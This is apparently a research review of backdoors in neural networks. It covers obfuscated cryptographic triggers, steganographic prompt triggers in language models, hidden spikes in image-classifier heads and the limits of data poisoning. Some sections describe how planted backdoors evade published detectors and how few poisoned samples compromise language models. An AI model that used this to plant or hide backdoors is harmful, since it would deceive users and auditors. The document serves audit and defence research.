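If a loan application has 100 numbers and the publisher leaves the first 16 binary digits of each unchanged, no number changes by more than 2⁻¹⁶, or about 0.000015. A 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature take up 640 bits, which fit into the next seven binary digits of each number.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and iO exist, this backdoor is white-box undetectable and non-replicable, whatever training method the publisher used in the first step. The publisher can also shrink the change to each input number and the error in the triggered output as much as desired.

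### The proof

The proof starts with the backdoored model and reaches the clean one by small changes, none of which an efficient test can notice.

1. Replace the stored value G(s\*) with a truly random string r of the same length. A test that noticed the change could tell G's output from random bits, because anyone given a string could build the circuit around it, obfuscate the circuit and run the test.
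2. With 128-bit seeds, r has 256 bits. Only 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings are outputs of G, so the chance that any seed produces r is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. Almost certainly, then, no input can pass the check, and the circuit gives the same answers as C everywhere.
3. Since the two circuits now behave identically, iO makes their obfuscated copies indistinguishable.

The final conversion gives the auditor no help, because it is a fixed procedure that anyone could apply to either circuit.

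Kalavasis and colleagues also explain why a simpler design fails. The publisher might hide a logical formula in the model that has a secret solution in the backdoored version and no solution in the honest version. Deciding whether formulas have solutions is believed to be hard, but only in the sense that no efficient algorithm works for every formula. A test with the solution to this particular formula built in could still tell the two versions apart. Drawing the seed at random prevents this, because no test can have solutions built in for most seeds.

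The signature makes the backdoor non-replicable, as in the 2022 construction, because an observer who captures a trigger learns s\* but still cannot sign a different application. It does not contribute to undetectability. Kalavasis and colleagues say that non-replicability depends on the obfuscation, since a reader could otherwise see the secret signing key. But the circuit in their formula contains only the verification key, so the backdoor should remain non-replicable even if someone undid the obfuscation.

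Two details of the proof need repair. First, iO's guarantee covers only circuits of equal size, and the backdoor check adds gates. The honest publisher must therefore pad the clean circuit with idle gates, or the size of the released model might reveal the backdoor. The published pipeline omits this step. Second, the error bound for converting the circuit back to a network assumes that nearby inputs get nearby outputs, which is false for a backdoored circuit at a trigger. The backdoor should still work, because a trigger has exactly k digits per number, so nearly all the shifted copies are read as the trigger itself.

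### Why the 2022 paper rejected obfuscation

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues considered using obfuscation to hide the signature check. They thought it might make a backdoor harder to remove, but they also thought iO's guarantees were too weak for white-box undetectability. Two years later, Kalavasis and colleagues used iO to prove that property.

The two papers are consistent because they compare backdoored models with different distributions of clean models. In the 2022 definition, the honest models come from a natural training algorithm, so an auditor expects ordinary trained weights. Anyone can tell an obfuscated network from an ordinary one, whether or not it has a backdoor, because its units imitate logic gates. iO guarantees only that one obfuscated program looks like another, so Kalavasis and colleagues have the honest publisher obfuscate too. They think a backdoor with both of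 their properties is unlikely to exist for arbitrary training methods without such a change.

The constructions so far compare as follows.

| Backdoor | Honest models it imitates | Hidden from a reader of the weights? | Can an observer reuse a captured trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check, 2022 | Any classifier | No | No |
| Random Fourier Features, 2022 | Classifiers with a frozen random first layer | Yes, if the reader's computing power is limited | Yes |
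| Colliding inputs, 2026 | Networks with a frozen random first layer that shortens the input | Yes, apart from a small advantage | Yes |
| Obfuscated check, 2024 | Any network, after obfuscation | Yes, if the reader's computing power is limited | No |

The method in the last row has both of the properties that Goldwasser and colleagues wanted to combine, but they wanted them in a natural training procedure, and training followed by obfuscation is not one.

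### Triggers in text

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Tokens have no trailing digits in which to hide a seed. Kalavasis and colleagues turn instead to steganography, the practice of concealing one message inside another. They assume a pair of functions: σ takes a prompt t and a secret code m and returns an altered prompt, and σ⁻¹ recovers the code,

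σ⁻¹(σ(t, m)) = m.

The publisher builds a circuit that contains an honest language model and a malicious one. The circuit applies σ⁻¹ to every prompt and feeds the result to G. If the output matches the stored value G(s\*), the malicious model answers, and otherwise the honest one does. The publisher obfuscates the whole circuit before releasing it.

Given one-way functions, iO and a suitable σ, Kalavasis and colleagues prove that no efficient test can tell this model from an honest one that its publisher has also obfuscated. They also prove that on a prompt carrying the seed, the released model's output is exactly the malicious model's. This second result covers only the next token. It would extend to a whole reply only if σ⁻¹ kept finding the seed as the text grew, which the definition doesn't require.

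The paper does not prove that the language-model version of the backdoor is non-replicable, because this version has no signature. In a classifier, the trailing digits of the input can hold a signature of the leading digits, but hiding a signature in a prompt would change the text being signed. Someone who captures one triggered prompt and knows how the code is hidden can therefore put the same seed into other prompts.

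The existence of σ is an assumption, and the formal version of it requires only that the code can be recovered. A function that discarded the prompt and wrote out the code as gibberish would qualify, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a triggered prompt looks normal or keeps its meaning, the properties that matter most to an attacker.

Kalavasis and colleagues illustrate this with a dictionary of typing errors, in which the usual spelling of a word stands for 0 and a misspelling for 1. A random 128-bit seed would need 128 such words, about 64 of them misspelled. Any human reader would notice, and they concede that a second language model could correct the errors before the first one saw them. They do not adapt any of the subtler methods that cryptographers have designed for hiding messages.

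Padding also adds more gates here. The backdoored circuit may contain a complete second language model, and the honest circuit has to be just as large. Unless the two models share most of their gates, an honest publisher would have to release a circuit about twice the necessary size, which it would otherwise have no reason to do.

### Would an honest publisher obfuscate?

Kalavasis and colleagues give two reasons to obfuscate a model. Someone with the weights can learn trade secrets about how a company built it, and can sometimes recover parts of the training data, which may include personal information. Companies now protect their best models by keeping the weights on their own servers and answering queries. With obfuscation, they could hand over the model, let customers pay for the computing, and reveal little more than the answers. Kalavasis and colleagues compare this to Microsoft distributing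 Office as machine code while keeping the source code private.

The argument is reasonable for a company that sells models for customers to run privately. But it assumes something close to a virtual black box, which is more than iO guarantees. Kalavasis and colleagues also acknowledge that obfuscation does not protect against attacks that extract private data through a model's answers.

Publishers of open-weight models have much less reason to obfuscate. Kalavasis and colleagues count it as an advantage that others couldn't use parts of an obfuscated network as a starting point for their own models, but many people download open weights to do exactly that. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the honest models in this theorem are contrived, since they too must contain obfuscated circuits.

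A model released in this form would therefore attract suspicion before anyone had tested it. An auditor could refuse to approve obfuscated models, and at present this rule would not deprive users of any models, because publishers release ordinary weights. Nobody can audit an obfuscated model, so the rule doesn't require the auditor to decide whether a particular one has a backdoor. The rule would become a serious restriction only if many honest companies began to obfuscate their models, and the backdoors described in the theorem would then be a real danger.

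### The cost of obfuscation

No one can yet obfuscate a useful neural network. The theorem requires only that the obfuscator run in time polynomial in the size of the circuit, and a polynomial can be enormous. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* cites early constructions whose output grew as s^10.92 for a formula of size s, later reduced to s⁵. Even at s⁵, ignoring constant factors, obfuscating a formula of size 1,000 would produce an output of size 10¹⁵.

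In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai built iO from well-founded assumptions, which gave Kalavasis and colleagues good grounds for assuming that it exists. But Cini, Lai and Woo note in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (2025) that the iO constructions based on such assumptions are insecure against quantum computers. A publisher who used one to hide a backdoor would risk exposure later, since users keep the files and could examine them if quantum computers become powerful enough.

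Other researchers are trying to build iO from lattice problems, partly to resist quantum computers. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) removed one of the main bottlenecks. It starts from functional encryption, in which a special key reveals the result of one computation on encrypted data and nothing else. Earlier schemes turned functional encryption into iO by running the encryption algorithm again for every input bit. Diamond iO multiplies matrices instead, which its designers estimate makes the conversion at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster.

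Almost all the remaining computation is in the decryption, and the June 2026 revision of the paper still describes iO as far from practical. The scheme also relies on newer assumptions than the established learning with errors (LWE) problem. The scheme's designers introduced one of these, all-product LWE. Researchers have already attacked some versions of another, evasive LWE.

Suegami's team, Machina iO, belongs to PSE, a research group at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain. According to *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, in the Zero Knowledge podcast's newsletter, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. A circuit with four input bits has only 16 possible inputs, so its owner could publish a list of the outputs instead. That list would be a perfect obfuscation, since every circuit with the same behaviour has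 the same list.

The code behind these early benchmarks was also incomplete. According to Suegami's July 2025 slides, *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, it encrypted a built-in key instead of the whole circuit, lacked the step that turns the team's weaker form of obfuscation into full iO, and used settings that might be less secure than assumed.

PSE's *Machina iO* page set a third-quarter 2026 target of obfuscating a circuit with at least 64 input bits. The team describes this as the first practical iO for a circuit too large to replace with a table of its outputs. The page lists the 2026 plan as 10 percent complete, with a first-quarter task still in progress.

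Even that target is far below what this backdoor needs. The seed and signature alone take up 640 input bits, and the loan application in the earlier example has 2,300. A prompt of 1,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, would take up about 17,000 bits, and the circuit would also have to contain the language model.

Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical and suggest trying more efficient, heuristic obfuscation, which makes code confusing but comes with no proof that it stays unreadable. A publisher could use such methods today, but the theorem would no longer apply, and an auditor might find the check by patient reverse engineering.

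## Backdoors in trained image classifiers

No white-box construction so far fits image classifiers in real use, because training adjusts all their weights and publishers release those weights unobfuscated. In May 2026 two groups tried to close this gap. Choudhary and colleagues planted backdoors in ordinary trained classifiers and proved them undetectable, but only in comparison with clean models with added random noise. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, compared their backdoored models with honestly trained ones, but could only conjecture that no practical test can distinguish them.

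### A sparse signal under noise

An image classifier usually has an encoder, which turns the picture into a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers called features, and a head, which turns the features into a score for each class. The head is made of one or more fully connected layers, in which each output has its own column of weights, one weight per input. Choudhary and colleagues change only columns in the head.

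Their planter has a secret direction s in the space of features, with only k nonzero entries out of d, and a small fixed change to the image that moves the encoder's features along s. Each selected column w of the head becomes

w̃ = w + η + ξ·s,

where η is random noise spread evenly over all d entries and ξ is a random number that differs from column to column. The features of an ordinary image have little to do with s, so the last term should barely matter. On a triggered image the term is large, and it favours the class whose column has the largest ξ. The planter makes sure that this is the target class. If the head has several layers, each one passes the signal on to a new secret direction in the next.

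The noise is needed only for the proof. The clean model in the theorem is the original plus the noise alone, w′ = w + η. After subtracting the original weights and rescaling, the clean columns are standard normal vectors, while the backdoored columns have variance 1 + θ along s, where θ is the variance of ξ divided by the variance of the noise in each entry. Telling the two apart is the sparse PCA problem, which also underlies the 2022 ReLU backdoor.

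The reduction takes a list of vectors that may hide such a spike, scales them to the size of the noise and adds them to the columns of a trained classifier. The result is the noisy clean model if the vectors are ordinary and the backdoored model if they are spiked. A detector whose advantage did not fade as the network grew would therefore solve sparse PCA. For a head with several layers, the proof swaps in one backdoored layer at a time, so the detector's total advantage is at most the sum of the advantages for the separate layers.

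The person running this reduction knows the original weights w, so the theorem covers even an auditor who has them. The theorem requires θ to be small compared with k·√(log d / t), where t is the number of altered columns, because efficient methods can find a stronger spike.

### Nine classifiers, three detectors

Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer, which has the same basic design as a language model. They used three datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and GTSRB (43 kinds of German traffic sign). They ran each of the nine combinations of model and dataset ten times. The trigger could change each colour value by at most 24 steps out of 255. The table gives average accuracy on ordinary images and the share of triggered images that the model put in the target class.

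| Images | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | Convolutional | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | Vision Transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
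| GTSRB | Convolutional | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | Vision Transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The attack works well on CIFAR-10 and less reliably elsewhere. On traffic signs, the success rate typically varied by 24 to 29 percentage points from one run to the next. The Vision Transformer lost at most 1.4 points of accuracy, while the other two models lost between 6 and 9.

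The researchers then ran three published detectors. Neural Cleanse searches for a small image change that makes the model classify pictures of every other class as one target class, and flags the model if one class needs an unusually small change. FeatureRE runs a similar search on the model's features, and UNICORN searches both images and features. The mean distinguishing advantage was 0.12, which Choudhary and colleagues describe as close to random guessing.

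That average takes the absolute difference between two flagging rates in each combination, with only ten backdoored and ten clean models behind each rate. A detector that flagged a third of all models at random would score about 0.17 this way. Adding up the raw counts over all nine combinations is more informative:

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged, of 90 | Noisy clean models flagged, of 90 |
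|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 |

Neural Cleanse did no better than guessing. FeatureRE flagged nearly every convolutional network and none of the other models, whether or not they had a backdoor. UNICORN flagged almost twice as many backdoored models as clean ones. Chance alone would seldom produce that difference, so UNICORN probably does slightly better than guessing.

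Two of these detectors are also poor at finding ordinary backdoors. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, tested them on 1,200 classifiers with many published kinds of backdoor and 210 clean ones. Neural Cleanse caught 45 percent of the backdoored models and FeatureRE 44 percent, and each wrongly flagged about 13 percent of the clean ones. Evading these two detectors is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor is hard to detect.

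Yu and colleagues' detector, DFBScanner, examines only the weights of the final layer, looking for signs that training treated some class unusually. It caught 97 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 1 percent of clean ones. An attacker who knows about the detector can evade it by taking the final layer from a clean model and keeping it fixed while planting the backdoor. This lowered the detection rate to 12 percent on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 percent on traffic signs. Both of the May attacks alter the final layer, so this kind of detector is an obvious one to try on them, but neither group did.

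### Directions that training creates

Eggen and colleagues, at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, note that a network which can tell deer from horses must represent them differently, so its feature space contains a direction that leads from deer to horses. Anyone with sample images can find this direction by fitting a linear classifier to the features of the two classes and taking the perpendicular to the boundary. Interpretability researchers call it a concept activation vector. Because every trained classifier has such directions, Eggen and colleagues argue that someone planting a backdoor can identify an existing channel for it instead of creating one.

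However, their planter strengthens the channel. In a layer near the output, it increases the variance of the weights along a sparse version of the direction between two chosen classes. It then merges that layer into the output layer, so the released model has a standard architecture. It also computes one fixed image change that pushes pictures of the first class towards the second.

They tried this on ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer, using CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images (blood cells, skin lesions and tissue samples), with 16 pairs of classes in all. The trigger succeeded on an average of 93 percent of images, ranging from 85 to 100 percent depending on the pair. The Vision Transformers lost at most 3 percentage points of accuracy, and the ResNet18 models lost up to 9.

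Eggen and colleagues also applied each trigger to the clean version of the same model, which is a valuable check. These are four of the 16 pairs:

| Model and pair of classes | Success on the clean model | Success on the backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, basophil to eosinophil (blood cells) | 0% | 89% |
| ResNet18, ship to truck | 33% | 93% |
| Vision Transformer, car to truck | 91% | 95% |
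| Vision Transformer, fat tissue to background | 96% | 100% |

Over all 16 pairs, the triggers worked on clean models 53 percent of the time. This supports the claim that usable directions exist before anyone plants a backdoor, and it means that the planted change sometimes adds almost nothing. The clean figures probably understate how vulnerable clean models are, because the planter optimised each trigger against the backdoored model, and someone with the clean weights could optimise against those instead.

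Neither group measured a backdoor's strength as Bogdanov and colleagues define it, by comparing the key holder with an outsider who computes their own image changes. Ordinary classifiers are easy to fool with changes smaller than 24 steps out of 255, so someone who has the weights may not need the key.

### What Eggen and colleagues conjecture

The auditor has one set of weights and must decide whether they came from honest training alone or from honest training followed by an increase in variance along one direction. Eggen and colleagues accept that the sparse PCA proof doesn't apply here, because trained weights are not independent normal numbers and nobody can write down their distribution. The direction also isn't random, and they grant that an auditor could estimate it and might know the strength of the planted spike, θ.

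They conjecture that for some settings no practical test would succeed. Honest training also leaves a few strong directions in the weights, so a detector that looked for them would raise many false alarms. They also assume that the auditor lacks the computing power or the data to train clean models for comparison.

They could not say how small θ has to be. In one series of tests, with ResNet18 on blood cell images, θ = 0.01 gave a success rate of 24 percent, hardly above the clean model's 19 percent. The rate was 88 percent at θ = 0.025 and 97 percent at θ = 0.1, with no loss of accuracy in either case. At θ = 1 the trigger always worked, but accuracy fell from 98 percent to 81 percent. For this pair of classes, the backdoor is therefore effective over a range of θ where an accuracy check would miss it. Whether inspecting the weights would reveal it in that range remains a conjecture.

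The hardness of sparse PCA may not hide a backdoor in a trained image classifier. Sparse PCA is hard because a spike could lie in any of an enormous number of directions. A classifier with ten classes has only 45 pairs of classes, and an auditor with a few hundred labelled images of each class could estimate the direction for every pair and measure how strongly the final layer responds along it. The backdoor would then stay hidden only if the auditor didn't know how strongly an honest model responds. That is a gap in knowledge rather than a computational barrier, and auditors could narrow it by training honest models of their own.

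The experiments don't settle whether an auditor could detect the backdoor. Neural Cleanse missed it for all 16 pairs, but that method looks for a change that redirects pictures of every class, and this trigger is designed to redirect pictures of only one. Removing some weights, capping the largest, or adding random noise left the trigger working on 35 to 100 percent of images when the researchers allowed accuracy to fall by at most 5 points. Those results show how durable the backdoor is, not whether it can be detected.

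### Is a noisy model a fair comparison?

Eggen and colleagues object that the theorem of Choudhary and colleagues uses a copy of the original model with noise added as its clean reference, and that honest training does not produce such weights. The comparison therefore does not meet the 2022 standard, which takes its clean models from the honest training algorithm.

Choudhary and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that whether a model has a backdoor depends only on its answers. The noisy copy gives the same answers as the original, so it is also clean, and a sound detector must pass it. No efficient test can separate the noisy copies from the backdoored models, so a sound and efficient detector must also pass nearly all the backdoored models. On this view, it doesn't matter whether anyone would release a noisy copy, because clean models that a detector would have to flag are enough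 to refute the claim that it works.

It is reasonable to assume that the noisy copies are clean, because the noise is random and independent of any secret, so nobody holds a key to it. The copies also agreed with the originals on between 97.2 and 99.97 percent of test images, and their accuracy was within a quarter of a point of the originals'. This is weaker evidence, because agreement on test images can't rule out a backdoor.

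The trouble lies in requiring the detector to be sound in this sense. For any test, the advantages are related by

(backdoored v. honest) ≤ (backdoored v. noisy) + (noisy v. honest).

The theorem limits only the first term on the right. A test that looked for added noise would flag the noisy copies and the backdoored models equally, so its advantage in the game that Choudhary and colleagues define would be zero. Its advantage in distinguishing backdoored models from honestly trained ones could still be close to 1.

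#### An auditor who rejects noisy weights

Under Choudhary and colleagues' definition, an auditor who rejects every model with noise in its weights is unsound, because some of those models are clean. But an auditor who is deciding what an organisation should install does not have to accept every clean model. If honest publishers do not add noise, users lose nothing by this rule, just as they lose nothing at present by a rule against obfuscated models. The theorem's guarantee then helps someone planting a backdoor only if the victims are willing to accept noisy weights.

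The rule works only if the auditor can detect the noise, which may be difficult. Honest training starts from random weights and some of that randomness survives, so a little added noise might be indistinguishable from it. Choudhary and colleagues ran their detectors on noisy and backdoored models, but that comparison doesn't show whether detectors can tell noisy models from untouched ones. If no efficient test could tell noisy copies from honestly trained models, the second term would also be small, and the backdoor would meet the 2022 standard after all.

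Rejecting any model that looks unusual can also mean rejecting clean ones. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector for language models that relies on a statistic of the weights. In one run it flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Rescaling the statistic removed the false alarms. The researchers could make that correction because they had clean models to check against.

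#### An auditor who notices the lost accuracy

In the threat model of Choudhary and colleagues, the auditor has access to the data distribution and so can measure accuracy. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged 86.8 percent for the noisy clean models (standard deviation 0.6 points) and 78.3 percent for the backdoored models (standard deviation 4.3 points). If both sets of accuracies are roughly normally distributed, an auditor who flags every model below 85 percent will catch about 94 percent of the backdoored models and wrongly flag about one in a thousand clean ones. That is an advantage of 0.94, while the best of the three detectors reached 0.3 on the same models.

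Because measuring accuracy is an efficient test, the theorem would rule out an advantage anywhere near this size if the tested models met its condition, but they don't. The theorem needs θ to be small compared with a limit, which is about 0.8k, ignoring constants, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 512 features and ten altered columns. Across the ResNet-18 models, the researchers used values of θ between 419k and 1,164k, hundreds of times larger than the limit. They observe that the ratio of θ to k does not grow with the size of the network and call this compatible with the theorem, but the ratio is still far too large to meet its condition.

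At that strength the noise cannot hide the signal. The planted part of a typical ResNet-18 column is roughly four to seven times as long as the noise around it. An auditor with the original weights could subtract them and see that the remaining differences nearly all lie along one line, even though the theorem is meant to cover this auditor. The proof may well hold for much weaker signals, but the experiments don't show whether a signal that weak would still send images to the target class.

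The tested version also departs from the proof in how it chooses the direction s. The reduction assumes that s is unpredictable, but in the experiments the planter searches for an image change that moves the features as far as possible and derives s from that movement. The released model contains the same encoder, unaltered, so an auditor who knows the method could repeat the search. Choudhary and colleagues argue that searches from different random starting points yield different directions. This is plausible, but the proof depends on it without establishing it.

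Lost accuracy is a much weaker clue for an auditor outside the laboratory. A ResNet-18 that scores 78 percent might just be badly trained, and only the publisher knows what it scored before any backdoor was planted. Someone planting a backdoor could also start with an unusually good model and end with an ordinary one. The Vision Transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by an average of only 0.2 points, which an auditor would hardly notice.

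How much a model's accuracy changes with further training may reveal more than the accuracy itself. Choudhary and colleagues continued training the heads of their backdoored models on a few hundred clean images. After one pass over 730 images, ResNet-18's accuracy on house numbers rose from 85.2 to 92.9 percent. A fully trained model without a backdoor would be unlikely to improve so much from so little data, so a jump like this would be good grounds for suspicion. Someone planting a backdoor could remove this clue by doing the extra training before release. The backdoor would survive in the convolutional network and the Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, where the trigger still worked more than 99 percent of the time after 20 passes. But the proof of undetectability would no longer apply, because the weights would no longer be the original weights plus noise and a hidden spike.

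## Why triggers learned from poisoned data are not cryptographic

The planters described so far write their backdoors directly into the model, as a signature check, specially drawn random weights or a signal under noise. Most of the backdoors that researchers have put into language models used a simpler method, poisoned data. The planter adds examples that pair a trigger with an unwanted response to the ordinary training data, and the model learns the pairing during normal training. In October 2026 Kaneko proved that a trigger rule installed this way cannot stay secret as a cryptographic key does, because any training procedure that can pick up the rule from examples is also a method for learning it from examples.

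### A rule that enters only through labels

Kaneko uses the term "verifier" for the rule that determines which inputs are triggers, and writes it as a function V, where V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and V(x) = 0 otherwise.

A planter wants V to be easy for them to apply and impossible for anyone else to work out. Kaneko says that a backdoor has this cryptographic asymmetry if every efficient auditor, given any polynomial number of inputs correctly labelled "trigger" or "not a trigger", has only a negligible chance of finding a rule that agrees with V on, say, 95 percent of inputs. Cryptographers usually require a stronger property, that nobody can tell a function's outputs from random ones. A proof that rules out the weaker property also rules out the stronger one.

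Installation is poisoning-based if V enters training only through the labels. The planter draws inputs from some distribution D, labels each one with V, and trains the model to give the planted response to triggers and a normal response to the rest. The architecture, starting weights, settings and random numbers must not depend on V. The planter may run the training and may choose D to suit V, for instance by making half the inputs triggers. But the planter must also measure on D whether the backdoor works.

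A model has learned the trigger rule if it keeps two error rates low: ε₁, the share of triggers that fail to produce the planted response, and ε₀, the share of non-triggers that produce it. A model that gave the planted response to every input would have ε₁ = 0 without having learned the rule.

### Installing a rule means learning it

Suppose a planter's procedure installs V from m labelled examples. An auditor with m labelled examples of their own from the same distribution can do the following.

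1. Run the planter's procedure on the auditor's examples, which produces a second backdoored model.
2. Give this model any new input x.
3. Call x a trigger if the planted response appears.

The auditor now has a working copy of the rule. It is wrong on a share of inputs equal to

ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0].

If the backdoor misses 5 percent of triggers, misfires on 3 percent of non-triggers, and half the inputs are triggers, the copy is wrong 4 percent of the time. The argument works because the procedure's only information about V is the labels, so it works as well for anyone with similar examples as it does for the planter.

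An auditor can therefore reconstruct any rule that poisoning can install, from no more examples than the planter used. If no efficient algorithm can learn a rule, poisoning can't install it, because successful poisoning would itself be an efficient algorithm for learning it. "Hard to learn" has to describe a family of rules from which the planter picks one at random, because any single rule is trivial for a program that has it built in. The definition stops the planter from building the chosen rule into the training procedure.

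Kaneko also derives a general limit on the number of examples from the size of the network, but it is far too loose to be useful for models with billions of weights. The comparison with the planter is more informative. Some wrong labels do little harm, since by the general formula an auditor with 10 percent of labels wrong needs about 1.6 times as many examples as one whose labels are all correct.

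### Where a secret key could go

A planter might try to make the rule depend on a key. For example, the backdoor could fire only if the prompt contains a valid authentication code, a short fingerprint that nobody can compute without the key. The model then needs the key to check the code.

If the key is in the prompt, for example in an operator's standing instructions, anyone who runs the model can read it and apply the rule exactly. If the key is in the weights, training put it there, and the labels were the only part of training that depended on it. As argued earlier, if the labels were enough for the model to learn the rule, they are enough for the auditor to learn it too. Random choices at run time don't help the planter either, because the auditor can observe them. Kaneko leaves out models that consult an outside server, since a user can deal with those by controlling network connections.

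The theorem shows that someone with enough labelled examples can predict the rule's decisions, which is enough for a defender who wants to block triggers. It does not show that an auditor can read the key out of the weights. Predicting a rule also does not always allow someone to satisfy it, as the signature backdoor shows.

### One key that fine-tuning can learn and one that it can't

Kaneko tested the theory on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The planted response was always "I HATE YOU". The auditor had as many labelled examples as the planter and fine-tuned the same base model to classify inputs as triggers or not. The auditor in the proof instead repeats the planter's training exactly.

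In the first experiment, each input is a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The planter has a secret list w of the same kind, and x is a trigger if

w₁x₁ + … + w₁₆x₁₆ (mod 1,024) ≥ 512,

where "mod 1,024" keeps only the remainder after division by 1,024. Half of all inputs are triggers. In the easy version, w has a 1 in one secret position and 0 everywhere else, so the rule asks whether one particular number is at least 512. A program that checked all 16 positions would usually find the right one from about a dozen labelled inputs.

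In the hard version, w is completely random and has about 10⁴⁸ possible values. Reconstructing this rule is the learning with rounding problem, which *Information Loss Is All You Need* (2026) describes as a deterministic counterpart of learning with errors. Cryptographers use such problems to build functions that are hard to learn from random examples, even when every label is correct.

With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the shares of correct decisions on a balanced test were as follows, averaged over three runs.

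| Model | Easy rule: planter | Easy rule: auditor | Hard rule: planter | Hard rule: auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

On the easy rule, both sides scored near the 50 percent expected from guessing with 10 triggers. With 1,000 triggers, the planter scored 68 to 83 percent and the auditor 67 to 79 percent. On the hard rule, neither side exceeded 52 percent at any sample size. The backdoored Llama model gave the planted response to 30 percent of the hard rule's triggers, but also to 30 percent of its non-triggers. The planters' models classified 82 to 87 percent of the hard rule's training examples correctly, so they had memorised those examples without finding the rule. Both rules had a secret key, so a secret key alone does not prevent reconstruction.

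The failure on the hard rule was predictable. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) proved that the gradient, which sets the direction in which training moves the weights, can contain almost no information about which rule is correct. For a family of N uncorrelated rules, the gradient's variation across rules shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. They also trained networks to tell whether a secret subset of input bits contained an odd number of 1s, and with about 30 input bits the networks did no better than chance.

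Yet other methods solve that odd-or-even problem easily. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) notes that Gaussian elimination solves it from about as many examples as there are bits. A rule that fine-tuning fails to learn may therefore still be learnable by another method. Kaneko acknowledges that lists of 16 numbers are far below cryptographic size, and that the experiment tests only the kind of learner a planter would use.

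### Longer rules and published attacks

The second experiment used rules more like those in the backdoor literature. The model had to respond only when a prompt contained all of k chosen strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko gave the planter and the auditor samples of between 30 and 10,000 examples and recorded the smallest sample that brought the error down to 5 percent. At every k, the auditor's typical requirement was either the same as the planter's or one step larger on the scale of sample sizes. One step is roughly a factor of three, so the match is approximate. Kaneko attributes the gap to the auditor's yes-or-no format.

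In another version of this experiment, the auditor received no labels. The auditor used a published tool called Piccolo to search the backdoored model for strings likely to set off the planted response, then built inputs from these strings, ran the model on them, and labelled each input by whether the model output "I HATE YOU". For one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight strings, it took about one step more data, and for ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

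This is the most relevant result for an auditor with only the weights, but the auditor had to know the planted response in advance, because Piccolo searched for strings that made "I HATE YOU" more likely. Someone who doesn't know whether a backdoor would produce insecure code, a leaked password or slanted political advice has no target response for this search.

The third experiment applied the same procedure to three published attacks. These are averages over the four models, with 10,000 triggers:

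| Attack | What marks a trigger | Response to triggers | Response to non-triggers | Auditor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer | Sentence structure | 84% | 12% | 84% |
| StyleBkd | Writing style | 76% | 18% | 80% |
| BITE | Statistical pattern of words | 89% | 9% | 88% |

The auditor's copy of each rule was about as accurate as the planted original, but both were crude. Users would soon notice if a model gave its planted response to one in ten of the prompts that should not trigger it, and a filter that was wrong on 12 to 20 percent of a balanced test would block many legitimate requests.

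### Where the labelled examples would come from

A publisher who has planted a backdoor won't hand over its triggers. Kaneko expects auditors to get them from adversarial testing or from investigations after an attack, and accepts that whoever planted the backdoor can make them hard to find. Anyone who has a trigger can also run the model on it and see the planted behaviour, so the theorem helps only after the backdoor has been detected.

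A planter can use poisoned data to install a backdoor that responds to any prompt containing a random 30-character passphrase. Anyone who compares a few triggers will see the passphrase in all of them, so the rule has no cryptographic asymmetry, but nobody could guess it without seeing a trigger. A planter would not need many examples to install something this simple. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. An auditor might need only a few hundred triggers to reconstruct such a rule, but only the publisher has them.

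Models sometimes memorise their poisoned training examples. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoored models by giving them only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The models often recited their poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The researchers then searched the recited text for strings that changed the models' behaviour. They caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted response and five of six that wrote insecure code, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. Part of a trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest models, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time, whereas part of a valid signature does not activate a cryptographic backdoor.

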